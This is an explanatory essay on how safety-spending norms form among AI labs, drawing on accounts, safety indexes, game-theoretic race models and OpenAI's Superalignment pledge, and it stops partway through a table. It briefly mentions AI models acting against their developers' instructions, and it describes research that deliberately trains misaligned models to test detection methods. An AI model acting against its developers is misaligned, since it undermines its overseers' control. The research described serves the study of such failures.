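# How norms for safety spending at AI labs form and change

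## What safety spending is, and how much of it can be seen

AI labs are the companies that develop the large AI models behind chatbots, coding assistants and similar products. The best known in the United States are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their competitors include Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. Many people at these companies think that a powerful model could do serious harm, for instance by helping a criminal break into computer networks or by acting against its developers' instructions. Safety spending is the money, compute and staff time that a lab devotes to work meant to make such harm less likely, along with the delays it accepts for that purpose.

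No law sets how much an AI lab must spend on safety. Each lab decides for itself, based partly on what its rivals do and on what employees, investors, customers and governments expect of it. Outsiders can see very little of this spending, which makes those decisions hard to study.

### What the money buys

A lab's largest cost is compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Labs use compute to answer customers' requests with finished models, to do capability research (work meant to make models more powerful), and to do safety research.

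Capability research includes more than training the next flagship model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs accounted for about 12 and 23 percent of research compute spending. A safety team that wants more chips is therefore mostly asking colleagues to run fewer experiments, which doesn't require cancelling a flagship model.

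Safety spending comes in several kinds. Alignment research, which aims to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, uses researchers' time and research compute. Testing means running evaluations to learn whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack. Monitoring means checking what models do during training and when customers use them. It uses extra compute for as long as the model runs, and this cost drew much more attention after the incidents of summer 2026. Security keeps outsiders from stealing the model. Some labs also give grants to researchers elsewhere.

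Unlike other safety spending, delay involves no payment. A lab that holds a model back gives up whatever the model would have earned in the meantime. Anthropic recently delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protections against theft, according to an Indian Express report on the company's stock-market filing. The security work will appear somewhere in Anthropic's expenses, but any earnings lost to the delay won't.

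Much safety spending is hard to separate from ordinary business spending. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it safer and also easier to sell. Good security protects the public from a stolen model and the company's trade secrets from competitors. Two accountants could therefore calculate quite different safety budgets for the same lab without either making a mistake.

### A share of what?

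People usually discuss safety spending as a percentage, which depends heavily on what the spending is divided by. For example, an invented lab has $20 billion in annual revenue and spends $10 billion on compute, with $4 billion going to serving customers and $6 billion to research. Safety research gets $600 million of the research compute. The lab employs 5,000 people, including 1,600 researchers, 400 of whom work on safety at a cost of $1 million each. With another $150 million for security and $50 million in outside grants, its safety spending totals $1.2 billion.

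| What the lab counts | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million of safety compute | $10 billion of compute for all uses | 6% |
| $600 million of safety compute | $6 billion of research compute | 10% |
| 400 safety staff | 5,000 employees | 8% |
| 400 safety staff | 1,600 researchers | 25% |
| $1.2 billion of safety outlay | $20 billion of revenue | 6% |

The lab's press office can truthfully announce 25 percent, and a critic can truthfully reply that the figure is 6.

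The numerator is just as open to interpretation. Suppose the lab also spends $200 million monitoring customers' traffic and books it as a cost of serving them. Counting that as safety compute would raise safety's share of all compute from 6 to 8 percent. If the lab instead holds back a model for a month and forgoes $500 million in sales, counting the lost sales as safety spending would raise safety's share of revenue from 6 to 8.5 percent.

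Growth can change the shares even if no one changes a decision about safety. Suppose the number of customers doubles, raising revenue to $40 billion and the compute used for serving to $8 billion, while research stays the same. Safety drops from 6 to 4.3 percent of all compute and from 6 to 3 percent of revenue, but remains 10 percent of research compute. Research compute is probably the best denominator for judging a lab's priorities, since safety and capability researchers draw on the same pool, but outsiders can rarely check it.

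Denain and Wu point out that a share of compute spending differs from a share of computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final training runs do. Chips sit idle while researchers wait between runs and when jobs fail and need debugging. A dollar spent on experiments therefore tends to buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

### When a practice is a norm

If most labs happened to give safety 10 percent of research compute, that alone would not make 10 percent a norm. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defined social norms by two expectations, both of which a person must hold to be willing to follow the norm. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough others in the group will follow it. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of those others think the person should follow it too, and might penalise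 anyone who doesn't.

Among companies, a norm is a practice that each firm follows because it expects other firms to follow it and believes that others expect it to do so. Those others can include a lab's own engineers and largest customers as well as its rivals. A norm of spending 10 percent on safety would exist if each lab believed that its competitors spent about that much and that someone whose opinion mattered to it would object if it spent less.

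A habit requires neither belief. For example, a lab that tests its models because faulty ones lose customers would keep testing even if every competitor stopped. Laws are different again because the state punishes violations regardless of what other firms do, so a company has a reason to comply even when it thinks its rivals are cheating.

Pledges are the easiest to mistake for norms. A pledge is one firm's public statement about its own future conduct, and a firm can make one even when nobody expects other firms to do the same. Examples include OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its compute for safety work and several labs' commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that Anthropic,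 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated such commitments. That all four did so suggests that the normative expectation was weak, or that each lab doubted the others would pause, even though similar promises from four companies can look like a norm.

### Counting what labs publish

Anyone testing whether a spending norm exists would first want to know what each lab spends. The most direct public attempt to compare labs uses publications as a stand-in for spending. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. One of Google's Gemini Flash models used each title to estimate the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability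 to a yes or a no, then fitted a curve of joined straight segments for each company to estimate the chance that a new publication on any given date is about safety.

The results did not match the labs' reputations. OpenAI's safety share had been rising, and Finke thought the company did much better than its critics say. Google DeepMind's had risen slightly, though its work leans heavily towards applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's had fallen, and Finke called the decline very robust. On this reading, Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and a newcomer judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

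I think Finke's publication count is a weak measure of spending, and Finke acknowledges this. It gives a short post the same weight as a year-long project that used thousands of chips. Companies also hold blog posts on their front pages to a higher standard than entries in an index of papers, and OpenAI's standard seems to be higher than Anthropic's. The samples are small too. OpenAI published 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would move a typical year's raw share by about 17 percentage points. Finke noted in a cross-post of the study that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do.

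Readers of the cross-post found further problems, and it helps to keep track of which way each one pushes:

- Anthropic publishes many alignment posts only on a separate website that the script did not cover. This lowers Anthropic's apparent share. If the company moved more of its safety writing there over the years, the move alone could produce a falling trend.
- Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its Gemini models, and this lowers its apparent share too.
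- Labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. That inflates the safety share at every lab, by an amount that only insiders know.

Finke also mentions safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seem to have more trouble than others getting resources or permission to publish. Where permission is the obstacle, the count would understate what the lab spends. Other errors push the count the opposite way, and no one can work out the net effect from public data. One commenter argued that the important question is what fraction of work on frontier language models concerns safety, and that outsiders cannot answer it because so little of that work is published. That objection seems right. The count is decent evidence of what labs choose to publish but a poor guide to their budgets.

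### What Anthropic's accounts show

Company accounts should show safety spending better than blog posts do. Anthropic made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on October 26, 2026. A company files an S-1 with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* that Anthropic would be the first standalone frontier lab to list. Tom's Hardware examines its cost lines most closely, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

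| Billions of dollars | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from customers | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Whole compute and infrastructure bill | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Part spent on running Claude for paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Part spent on free use of Claude (estimate, at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Part left for research, training and internal use (estimate, at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

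The last row is an estimate by Tom's Hardware of what remains of the compute bill after the two rows above it. Anthropic does not report this figure separately. On these numbers, research, training and internal use took at least 66 percent of compute in the first half of 2026, up from roughly 50 percent a year earlier.

This breakdown has no separate line for safety. Tom's Hardware describes three main costs: the cost of revenue, which is running Claude for paying customers; research and development, which is mostly compute; and sales and marketing. Alignment experiments presumably fall under research and development, along with the capability experiments they compete with, and some monitoring may fall under the cost of revenue. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.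 The published figures are equally consistent with safety research taking 5 percent of the $5.93 billion, or about $300 million of compute in six months, and with it taking 20 percent, or about $1.2 billion.

The accounts are more useful for showing how fast the denominator grows. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a safety team had received a fifth of Anthropic's compute budget in 2023 and the same dollar amount each year since, its share would now be about 0.2 percent.

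Stricter safeguards could cost Anthropic revenue from customers who break its rules. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic estimates between 5 and 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. With third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, the figure that Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that comes to roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of this revenue bears on safety, since a breach of commercial terms may harm only Anthropic. Still, the estimate suggests how large forgone revenue could be compared with a research budget.

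The missing safety line does not mean that Anthropic spends little on safety. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks the company wants to look as much like a normal business as possible to investors and plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about such costs in a prospectus and to advertise them on a research blog, so neither source is neutral.

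Less information is available about the other labs. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through a journalist's reporting. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the advisory newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, repeats the totals of $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, which don't include a figure for safety spending. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of much larger companies.

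Ready-made estimates of safety spending exist, but they are not trustworthy. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* puts "Safety & Alignment" at 5 to 8 percent of Anthropic's costs, or $400 million to $700 million a year, and at 1 to 3 percent for competitors. Its lines for training, inference and infrastructure add up to between $4.2 billion and $7 billion a year. Anthropic actually spent $7.33 billion on these in 2025 and, based on the threefold rise that Reuters reports, about $2.4 billion in 2024, so the table matches neither year. Since the table is wrong about the largest cost, there is no reason to believe its safety figure, which can't be checked. The same applies to any budget a chatbot produces on request, however tidy its ranges, because the chatbot has no access to the lab's accounts.

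### What the AI Safety Index grades

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that works on AI risk, has outside experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. In the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers assessed nine companies in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public material and what the companies told them, according to the AFP story *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, published by NDTV.

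Anthropic ranked first in the AI Safety Index with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta placed fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers gave no company an A in any category, and they found the industry's efforts against existential threats entirely inadequate.

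None of the six categories measures money, staff or compute. For an earlier edition of the index, the institute sent companies a survey with nine questions under the heading "Safety Practices, Frameworks, and Teams", so it has at least asked about the people who do the work. Answering is voluntary, and Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to the summer 2026 survey. Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, which it releases for anyone to download and modify. A lab could improve its grade by publishing a better framework without hiring more researchers, but it would gain nothing by doubling its safety compute without disclosing it. Labs cannot learn from the grades how much their rivals spend, but the grades still matter for norms because they show each lab what a group of outsiders thinks it should be doing.

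### Why hidden spending is hard to hold to a norm

One of Bicchieri's two expectations is that others follow the norm, but a lab can only expect its rivals to spend 10 percent on safety if it has some way of learning what they spend. Otherwise it relies on reputation and gossip, and reputations can be years out of date, as Finke's count illustrates despite its faults. If labs wrongly believe that their rivals spend less, they may cut their own spending and make the belief true. Suppose every lab spends 10 percent but believes the others spend 3. Each then has a reason to cut, even though all were complying at the start.

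Employees, customers and journalists also can't object to a cut unless they know about it, and they need to agree on what counts as a cut. The invented lab above could answer almost any accusation by switching denominators or by counting its security budget as safety spending. Insiders see more than the public does, and researchers who change jobs bring some knowledge with them, but a researcher on one team may not know the company-wide split either.

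Changes in usage policies are easier to see than changes in safety spending. Companies publish these policies, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all once banned military uses of their models, gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The reversals show that visibility is not enough to maintain a norm, but it did let critics name the companies and say roughly when they changed. If one of those labs had cut safety from 10 to 5 percent of its research compute over the same two years, no public document would show it.

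Outsiders can track some proxies for safety spending. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, and one could in principle count the safety roles, though a posting shows only that a lab plans to hire. Labs can also publish frameworks, let outside testers in or announce a delay. Expectations tend to form around these signs because outsiders can check them, so a lab under pressure to look responsible has reason to put its effort there first, even if another dollar would reduce more risk elsewhere.

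## Why one lab's safety spending depends on what the others do

Even if a lab knew its rivals' safety budgets, it would still have to decide whether to match them. Its choice depends on what it would lose by being the only careful lab and what it would gain by being the only careless one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when labs keep each other's safety spending high and when they push it down.

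### Two labs

Suppose two labs each choose between high and low safety spending. The table gives one lab's payoff for each combination, in whatever unit its owners care about. The same table applies to the other lab.

| | Rival spends high | Rival spends low |
|---|---|---|
| Spend high | 6 | 1 |
| Spend low | 7 | 4 |
| Spend low, with a penalty of 2 | 5 | 2 |

In the top two rows, if the rival spends high, a lab earns 7 by spending low and 6 by spending high. If the rival spends low, the lab earns 4 by spending low and 1 by spending high. Each lab therefore spends low whatever it expects the other to do, and both earn 4 when they could have earned 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, since a lab certain that its rival would spend high would still earn more by spending low.

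The bottom row shows the payoffs when customers, insurers or a regulator impose a penalty of 2 on low spending. Each lab now does best by matching what it expects the other to spend. If the other spends high, a lab gets 6 from spending high and 5 from spending low. If the other spends low, it gets 1 from spending high and 2 from spending low. Both labs spending high and both spending low are stable outcomes, because neither lab gains by changing its spending alone. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the others to.

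If a lab puts probability *p* on its rival spending high, its average payoff is 1 + 5*p* from high spending and 2 + 3*p* from low spending, so high spending is better when *p* is above one half. Two otherwise identical pairs of labs under the same penalty could settle on opposite outcomes because the labs in one pair started out slightly more suspicious of each other.

For the general condition, let *a* be the payoff when both spend high, *b* the payoff of a lone high spender, *c* that of a lone low spender, *d* the payoff when both spend low, and *f* the cost that outsiders impose on low spending. Both outcomes are stable when

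*c* − *a* < *f* < *d* − *b*.

The left side is what a lab gains by undercutting a careful rival (here 1), and the right side is what it loses by being careful alone (here 3). With a penalty below 1, low spending wins whatever the labs expect, and with a penalty above 3, high spending does. In between, a lab goes high if

*p* > (*d* − *b* − *f*) / ((*d* − *b*) − (*c* − *a*)).

That is 75 percent for a penalty of 1.5, 50 percent for 2, and 25 percent for 2.5.

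A penalty in the middle range can also leave both labs worse off without making anyone safer. If both keep safety spending low, a penalty of 2 cuts their payoffs from 4 to 2. If both choose high spending, neither pays the penalty. A regulator who cannot justify a penalty above 3 therefore also has to change what the labs expect of each other, perhaps by setting a date on which both must start spending more.

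### When cooperation holds

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, use a general version of the same table in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company cooperates by keeping its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level. Cooperating is rational if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the company's estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate, and *c* and *d* include any penalty. Cooperation becomes more likely as companies trust each other more (higher *p*), gain more from mutual cooperation (higher *a*), lose less by cooperating alone (higher *b*), gain less by defecting alone (lower *c*), and do worse when both defect (lower *d*).

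These five factors are not equally effective on their own. In the prisoner's dilemma above, raising *a* from 6 to 8 creates an assurance game, although each lab would spend high only if it were more than 75 percent sure that the other would too. Raising *b* from 1 to 5 instead creates a game in which each lab wants to do the opposite of its rival, so that one spends high and the other low. Askell and colleagues set such games aside, and note that more trust reduces the incentive to cooperate in them.

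Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have made carelessness expensive for drug companies. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

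Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may not be true. It also assumes that companies care only about profit, which they regard as a worst case, and that there are only two levels of spending. Finally, it assumes that each company understands the other's actions, which matters a great deal when the two interact repeatedly. Askell and colleagues argue that repetition usually helps, since a company can build trust early and retaliate later.

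However, a lab can retaliate only once it discovers that its rival has cut safety spending. Suppose the two labs in the original game, with no penalty, choose afresh every quarter. Each values the next quarter's payoff at 80 percent of this quarter's, perhaps because the race may be over by then, and each switches to low spending for good once it discovers a cut. A lab that cuts secretly gets 7 instead of 6 each quarter until its rival finds out, then 4 instead of 6. Cutting leaves the lab worse off overall if the secret lasts four quarters, but slightly better off if it lasts five. This assumes that the careful lab can't infer the cut from its own poor results. Outsiders can barely see safety spending, so a secret of that length seems quite possible.

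### A race for one prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put much more weight on winning in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

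A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The easiest case to solve is when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team chooses the same safety level, *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *se* to it, because otherwise a rival would win at the same level of safety. But it also makes its own AI riskier by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), which leaves a 1 − μ/(*en*) chance of disaster. If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

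Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
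| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, but when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, corner-cutting team wins. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak takes more risks.

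This finding is about knowledge of capability, so it doesn't conflict with the point that visible safety spending makes cooperation easier. But even for capability, other models give different results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. The firms find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden. The results probably differ because of timing. Teams in a single race have no later chance to respond to what they learn, whereas firms that adjust their speed to each other's over time need to know whether the other has sped up.

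Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose its safety level once, though they acknowledge that the model could be refined to follow a process over time. Their teams have no customers, no regulator and no reward for coming second. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, so it leaves out safety work that makes a product easier to sell.

### When compute gets cheaper

Labs buy their way forward with compute, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what its price does to safety. Each lab in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

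performance = *B* × (performance compute)^β

safety = *A* × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

In the model, a lab's safety is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. A lab's chance of winning the prize is its share of the labs' total performance. If a disaster happens, no lab gets the prize and every lab suffers a loss. The model has two versions, one in which any lab can cause the disaster and one in which only the winner can.

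The exponent θ measures the safety tax, which is the money, speed or performance given up to build a system more safely. When θ is high, each gain in performance makes safety much harder to achieve. Jensen and colleagues find that when labs are identical, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise, cheaper compute makes it safer.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a lab doubles all its compute while keeping the same split. Its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With θ = 1.5, odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 7.6 to 1, which lowers the probability of avoiding disaster from 90 to 88 percent. With θ = 0.5, the odds rise to about 10.7 to 1, or 91 percent. Under the higher safety tax (θ = 1.5), the lab would have to multiply its safety compute by 2.8 to offset a doubling of performance compute. If safety had 10 percent of total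 compute before, it would need nearly 14 percent afterwards. Under these assumptions, a lab that keeps its safety share constant becomes less likely to avoid disaster as it grows.

In the model, subsidising the careful lab doesn't always make the outcome safer. A subsidy large enough to put rivals out of contention can make the outcome as safe as desired, because the favoured lab no longer has to worry about performance and can spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger, because competitors cut safety to keep up and the favoured lab may not add enough to compensate. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the lab that thinks safety is harder to achieve is safer than subsidising its rival when their beliefs differ greatly, but often not when they differ a little.

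Jensen and colleagues could not prove these claims algebraically, so they solved the model numerically at many combinations of values and checked that each claim held. The model leaves out the entry and exit of firms and choices over several periods. The bigger weakness is that nobody knows the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves with compute in a regular way, but acknowledge that researchers have studied this far less than performance.

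### How many rivals

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of competing firms affects safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. They divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms in the model, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

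In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the firm that achieves AGI can expect to lose by it. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had stayed out of the race.

In an invented example, five equally matched firms race to build AGI, with a 30 percent chance that the race ends in catastrophe. Each firm loses 30 in a catastrophe, and the winner gains 10 if the race ends safely. The expected value of winning is therefore 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. But a firm that drops out still expects to lose 9 if the others carry on as before. If it stays in, its one-in-five chance of winning adds 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.4, so it expects to lose only 7.6. Such a firm could sincerely call for rules that slow everyone down while spending billions to go faster.

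Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but makes it safer only when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. If a firm can credibly commit to moving carefully, its competitors may also slow down, which in some cases leaves them all better off. This gives a lab a selfish reason to make its safety spending visible, though a promise it can quietly drop would have little effect.

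Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calls this a static race because firms choose between speed and safety only once. Firms in such a race therefore can't learn about the danger as they go or punish a rival that breaks its word. Gan also adds customers as a possible source of safety compute.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors increase the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn, who co-wrote the AGI model, studied firms whose unsafe activity threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. In his model, the most reckless firm determines which levels of activity can last. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more reduces the recklessness. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that competition can make firms release AI too early, or too late,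 because each waits to learn from the others' experiments. Whether merging labs would make AI safer therefore depends on which of these models the real race resembles.

### Six labs and a chain of followers

With more than two labs, the order in which they act matters. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied this kind of situation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a threshold model, each actor adopts a practice once a certain number of others, called its threshold, have done so.

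Suppose each of six labs will give safety a tenth of its research compute once a certain number of the others do, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The lab with threshold 0 adopts the practice regardless of the others. That satisfies the lab with threshold 1, those two satisfy the lab with threshold 2, and so on until all six have adopted it.

If one lab's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first lab adopts the practice and nobody follows, because every other lab is waiting for at least two adopters. Suppose a regulator then compels the lab with threshold 4 to adopt it. There are now two adopters, so both labs with threshold 2 join. That makes four, so the lab with threshold 3 joins, and then the lab with threshold 5. The regulator could then withdraw its order and nothing would change, since the lab it compelled needed four other adopters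 and now has five.

Before the regulator stepped in, one industry had full adoption and the other had a single adopter, even though five of the six labs were identical in both and the sixth differed by only one step. An outsider who saw only the adoption rates might wrongly conclude that firms in the first industry cared more about safety. Granovetter made the same point with a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99. If the person who waits for one rioter is replaced by someone who waits for two, only one person riots instead of all 100.

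Chains like this can also run backwards. Suppose all six labs have joined and the one with threshold 0 leaves, perhaps because a new owner wants the chips for something else. The lab that needs five others now sees only four, so it leaves too. The lab that needs four then sees three and leaves, and the rest follow in turn. If the lab with threshold 5 had left first, the other five would have stayed. The effect of one lab leaving therefore depends on which lab it is, and the thresholds are hard to know in advance, even for the labs themselves.

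The model gives every lab's example equal weight, although the market leader probably influences a small lab more than another small lab does. It also assumes that labs can see which others have adopted the practice, but they mostly can't see each other's safety spending.

### A tipping point in an experiment

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a small committed group can overturn an established practice. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Each player earned 10 cents if the two names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

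The experimenters then had confederates, whom the other players could not identify, insist on a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 percent of the members and failed every time. On average, only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and the new name won a majority every time. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

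Centola and colleagues had predicted a tipping point of about 25 percent from a computer model in which players use the name they have met most often in their last dozen or so encounters. They expected the tipping point to vary across settings, and they also ran the model with players who valued one name more than the other. When players valued the new name twice as much, a committed minority of less than 10 percent could tip the group. A committed minority could still win if players valued the old name twice as much, but it had to be larger.

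Even the existence of a tipping point may not carry over to AI labs. The experiment began with a game in which everyone wanted to choose the same name, neither name was better, and nobody could profit from choosing differently. In the original two-lab game, a lab does profit from spending low while its rival spends high, earning 7. A committed minority can't remove that incentive without changing the payoffs.

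The confederates also lost nothing by holding out, whereas a lab that keeps its safety spending high while others spend little may lose customers and staff, and eventually be unable to compete. The ordinary players were anonymous equals who saw their partner's choice after every round. Labs differ enormously in size, know who their rivals are, and can bargain with them or lobby for a rule that binds them.

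Nobody can observe a tipping point at 25 percent among six labs, because one lab is 17 percent of the group and two are 33 percent. In the threshold example, whether a single lab brought in all the others or none depended on the lab next in line. In an industry this small, knowing which lab would move second is more useful than knowing any general percentage.

### Why organisations grow alike

None of these models explains where a lab's payoffs or threshold come from. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered part of an answer in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), where they gave three reasons why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other.

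The simplest mechanism is compulsion, in which governments or other organisations that a firm depends on demand that it behave in a certain way. For an AI lab, those other organisations could include a cloud provider or a large customer. In the two-lab game, compulsion works as a penalty. In the threshold model, it can add the adopter needed to restart a stalled chain.

Firms also copy others that seem successful or legitimate when they don't know what works. Nobody knows how much safety spending is enough, so a lab's managers might reasonably look at what the leading lab spends and stay close to it. Other labs would then be as likely to copy a respected lab's cuts as its increases.

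The third reason is shared professional standards. People who trained together, read the same papers and move between employers bring similar ideas about proper work to each lab. If safety researchers at every lab came to regard running a certain test as part of basic competence, each lab's own staff would press it to run the test, even before any rival did. In the threshold model, that would lower several labs' thresholds at once.

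DiMaggio and Powell stressed that organisations can become more alike without getting better at their work. This is especially likely when firms imitate each other, because a firm can copy only what it can see. A lab could write its own version of a competitor's published safety policy within weeks without learning how many people or chips the competitor uses to carry it out.

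## OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI promised in its blog post *Introducing Superalignment* to devote a fifth of the compute it had at the time to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Labs rarely give a public figure for any part of their safety spending.

The post contains two versions of the promise. In the opening lines, OpenAI announces a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, and dedicates 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, OpenAI spreads the 20 percent "over the next four years" and devotes it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". In this version, the new team is only the "chief basic research bet", and OpenAI expects many other teams to contribute. A year later, OpenAI defended itself largely by relying on the second version.

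### What the Superalignment team was to do

At the time, labs aligned their models mostly by having people judge the models' answers. OpenAI expected this to fail once models produced work that people could not follow. Its Superalignment team had four years to find a replacement. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment research as a human, then use it to work out how to align more capable models.

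The team first needed a way to train such a system on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, using other AI systems to help judge the results. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and warning signs inside the model. To test the process, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods detected them.

In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike explained why this required so much compute. He wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research, which would multiply the human researchers' output by 100 or 1,000. After that, the team could get more research done mostly by buying more chips. He was less worried about the safety tax. A safer but less capable chatbot loses customers to its rivals, but an automated researcher used only inside OpenAI would have no market to compete in, so the team could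 accept a less efficient one.

### How a fifth shrinks

The words "to date" limit the pledge to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As the company adds chips, that amount becomes a smaller share of its total compute.

Suppose the 2023 pool can do 100 units of work a year and OpenAI's total compute doubles every year, to 200, 400 and then 800 units. The table shows the share of each year's compute that would go to safety under four readings of the pledge.

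| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever compute OpenAI has | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 pool, every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
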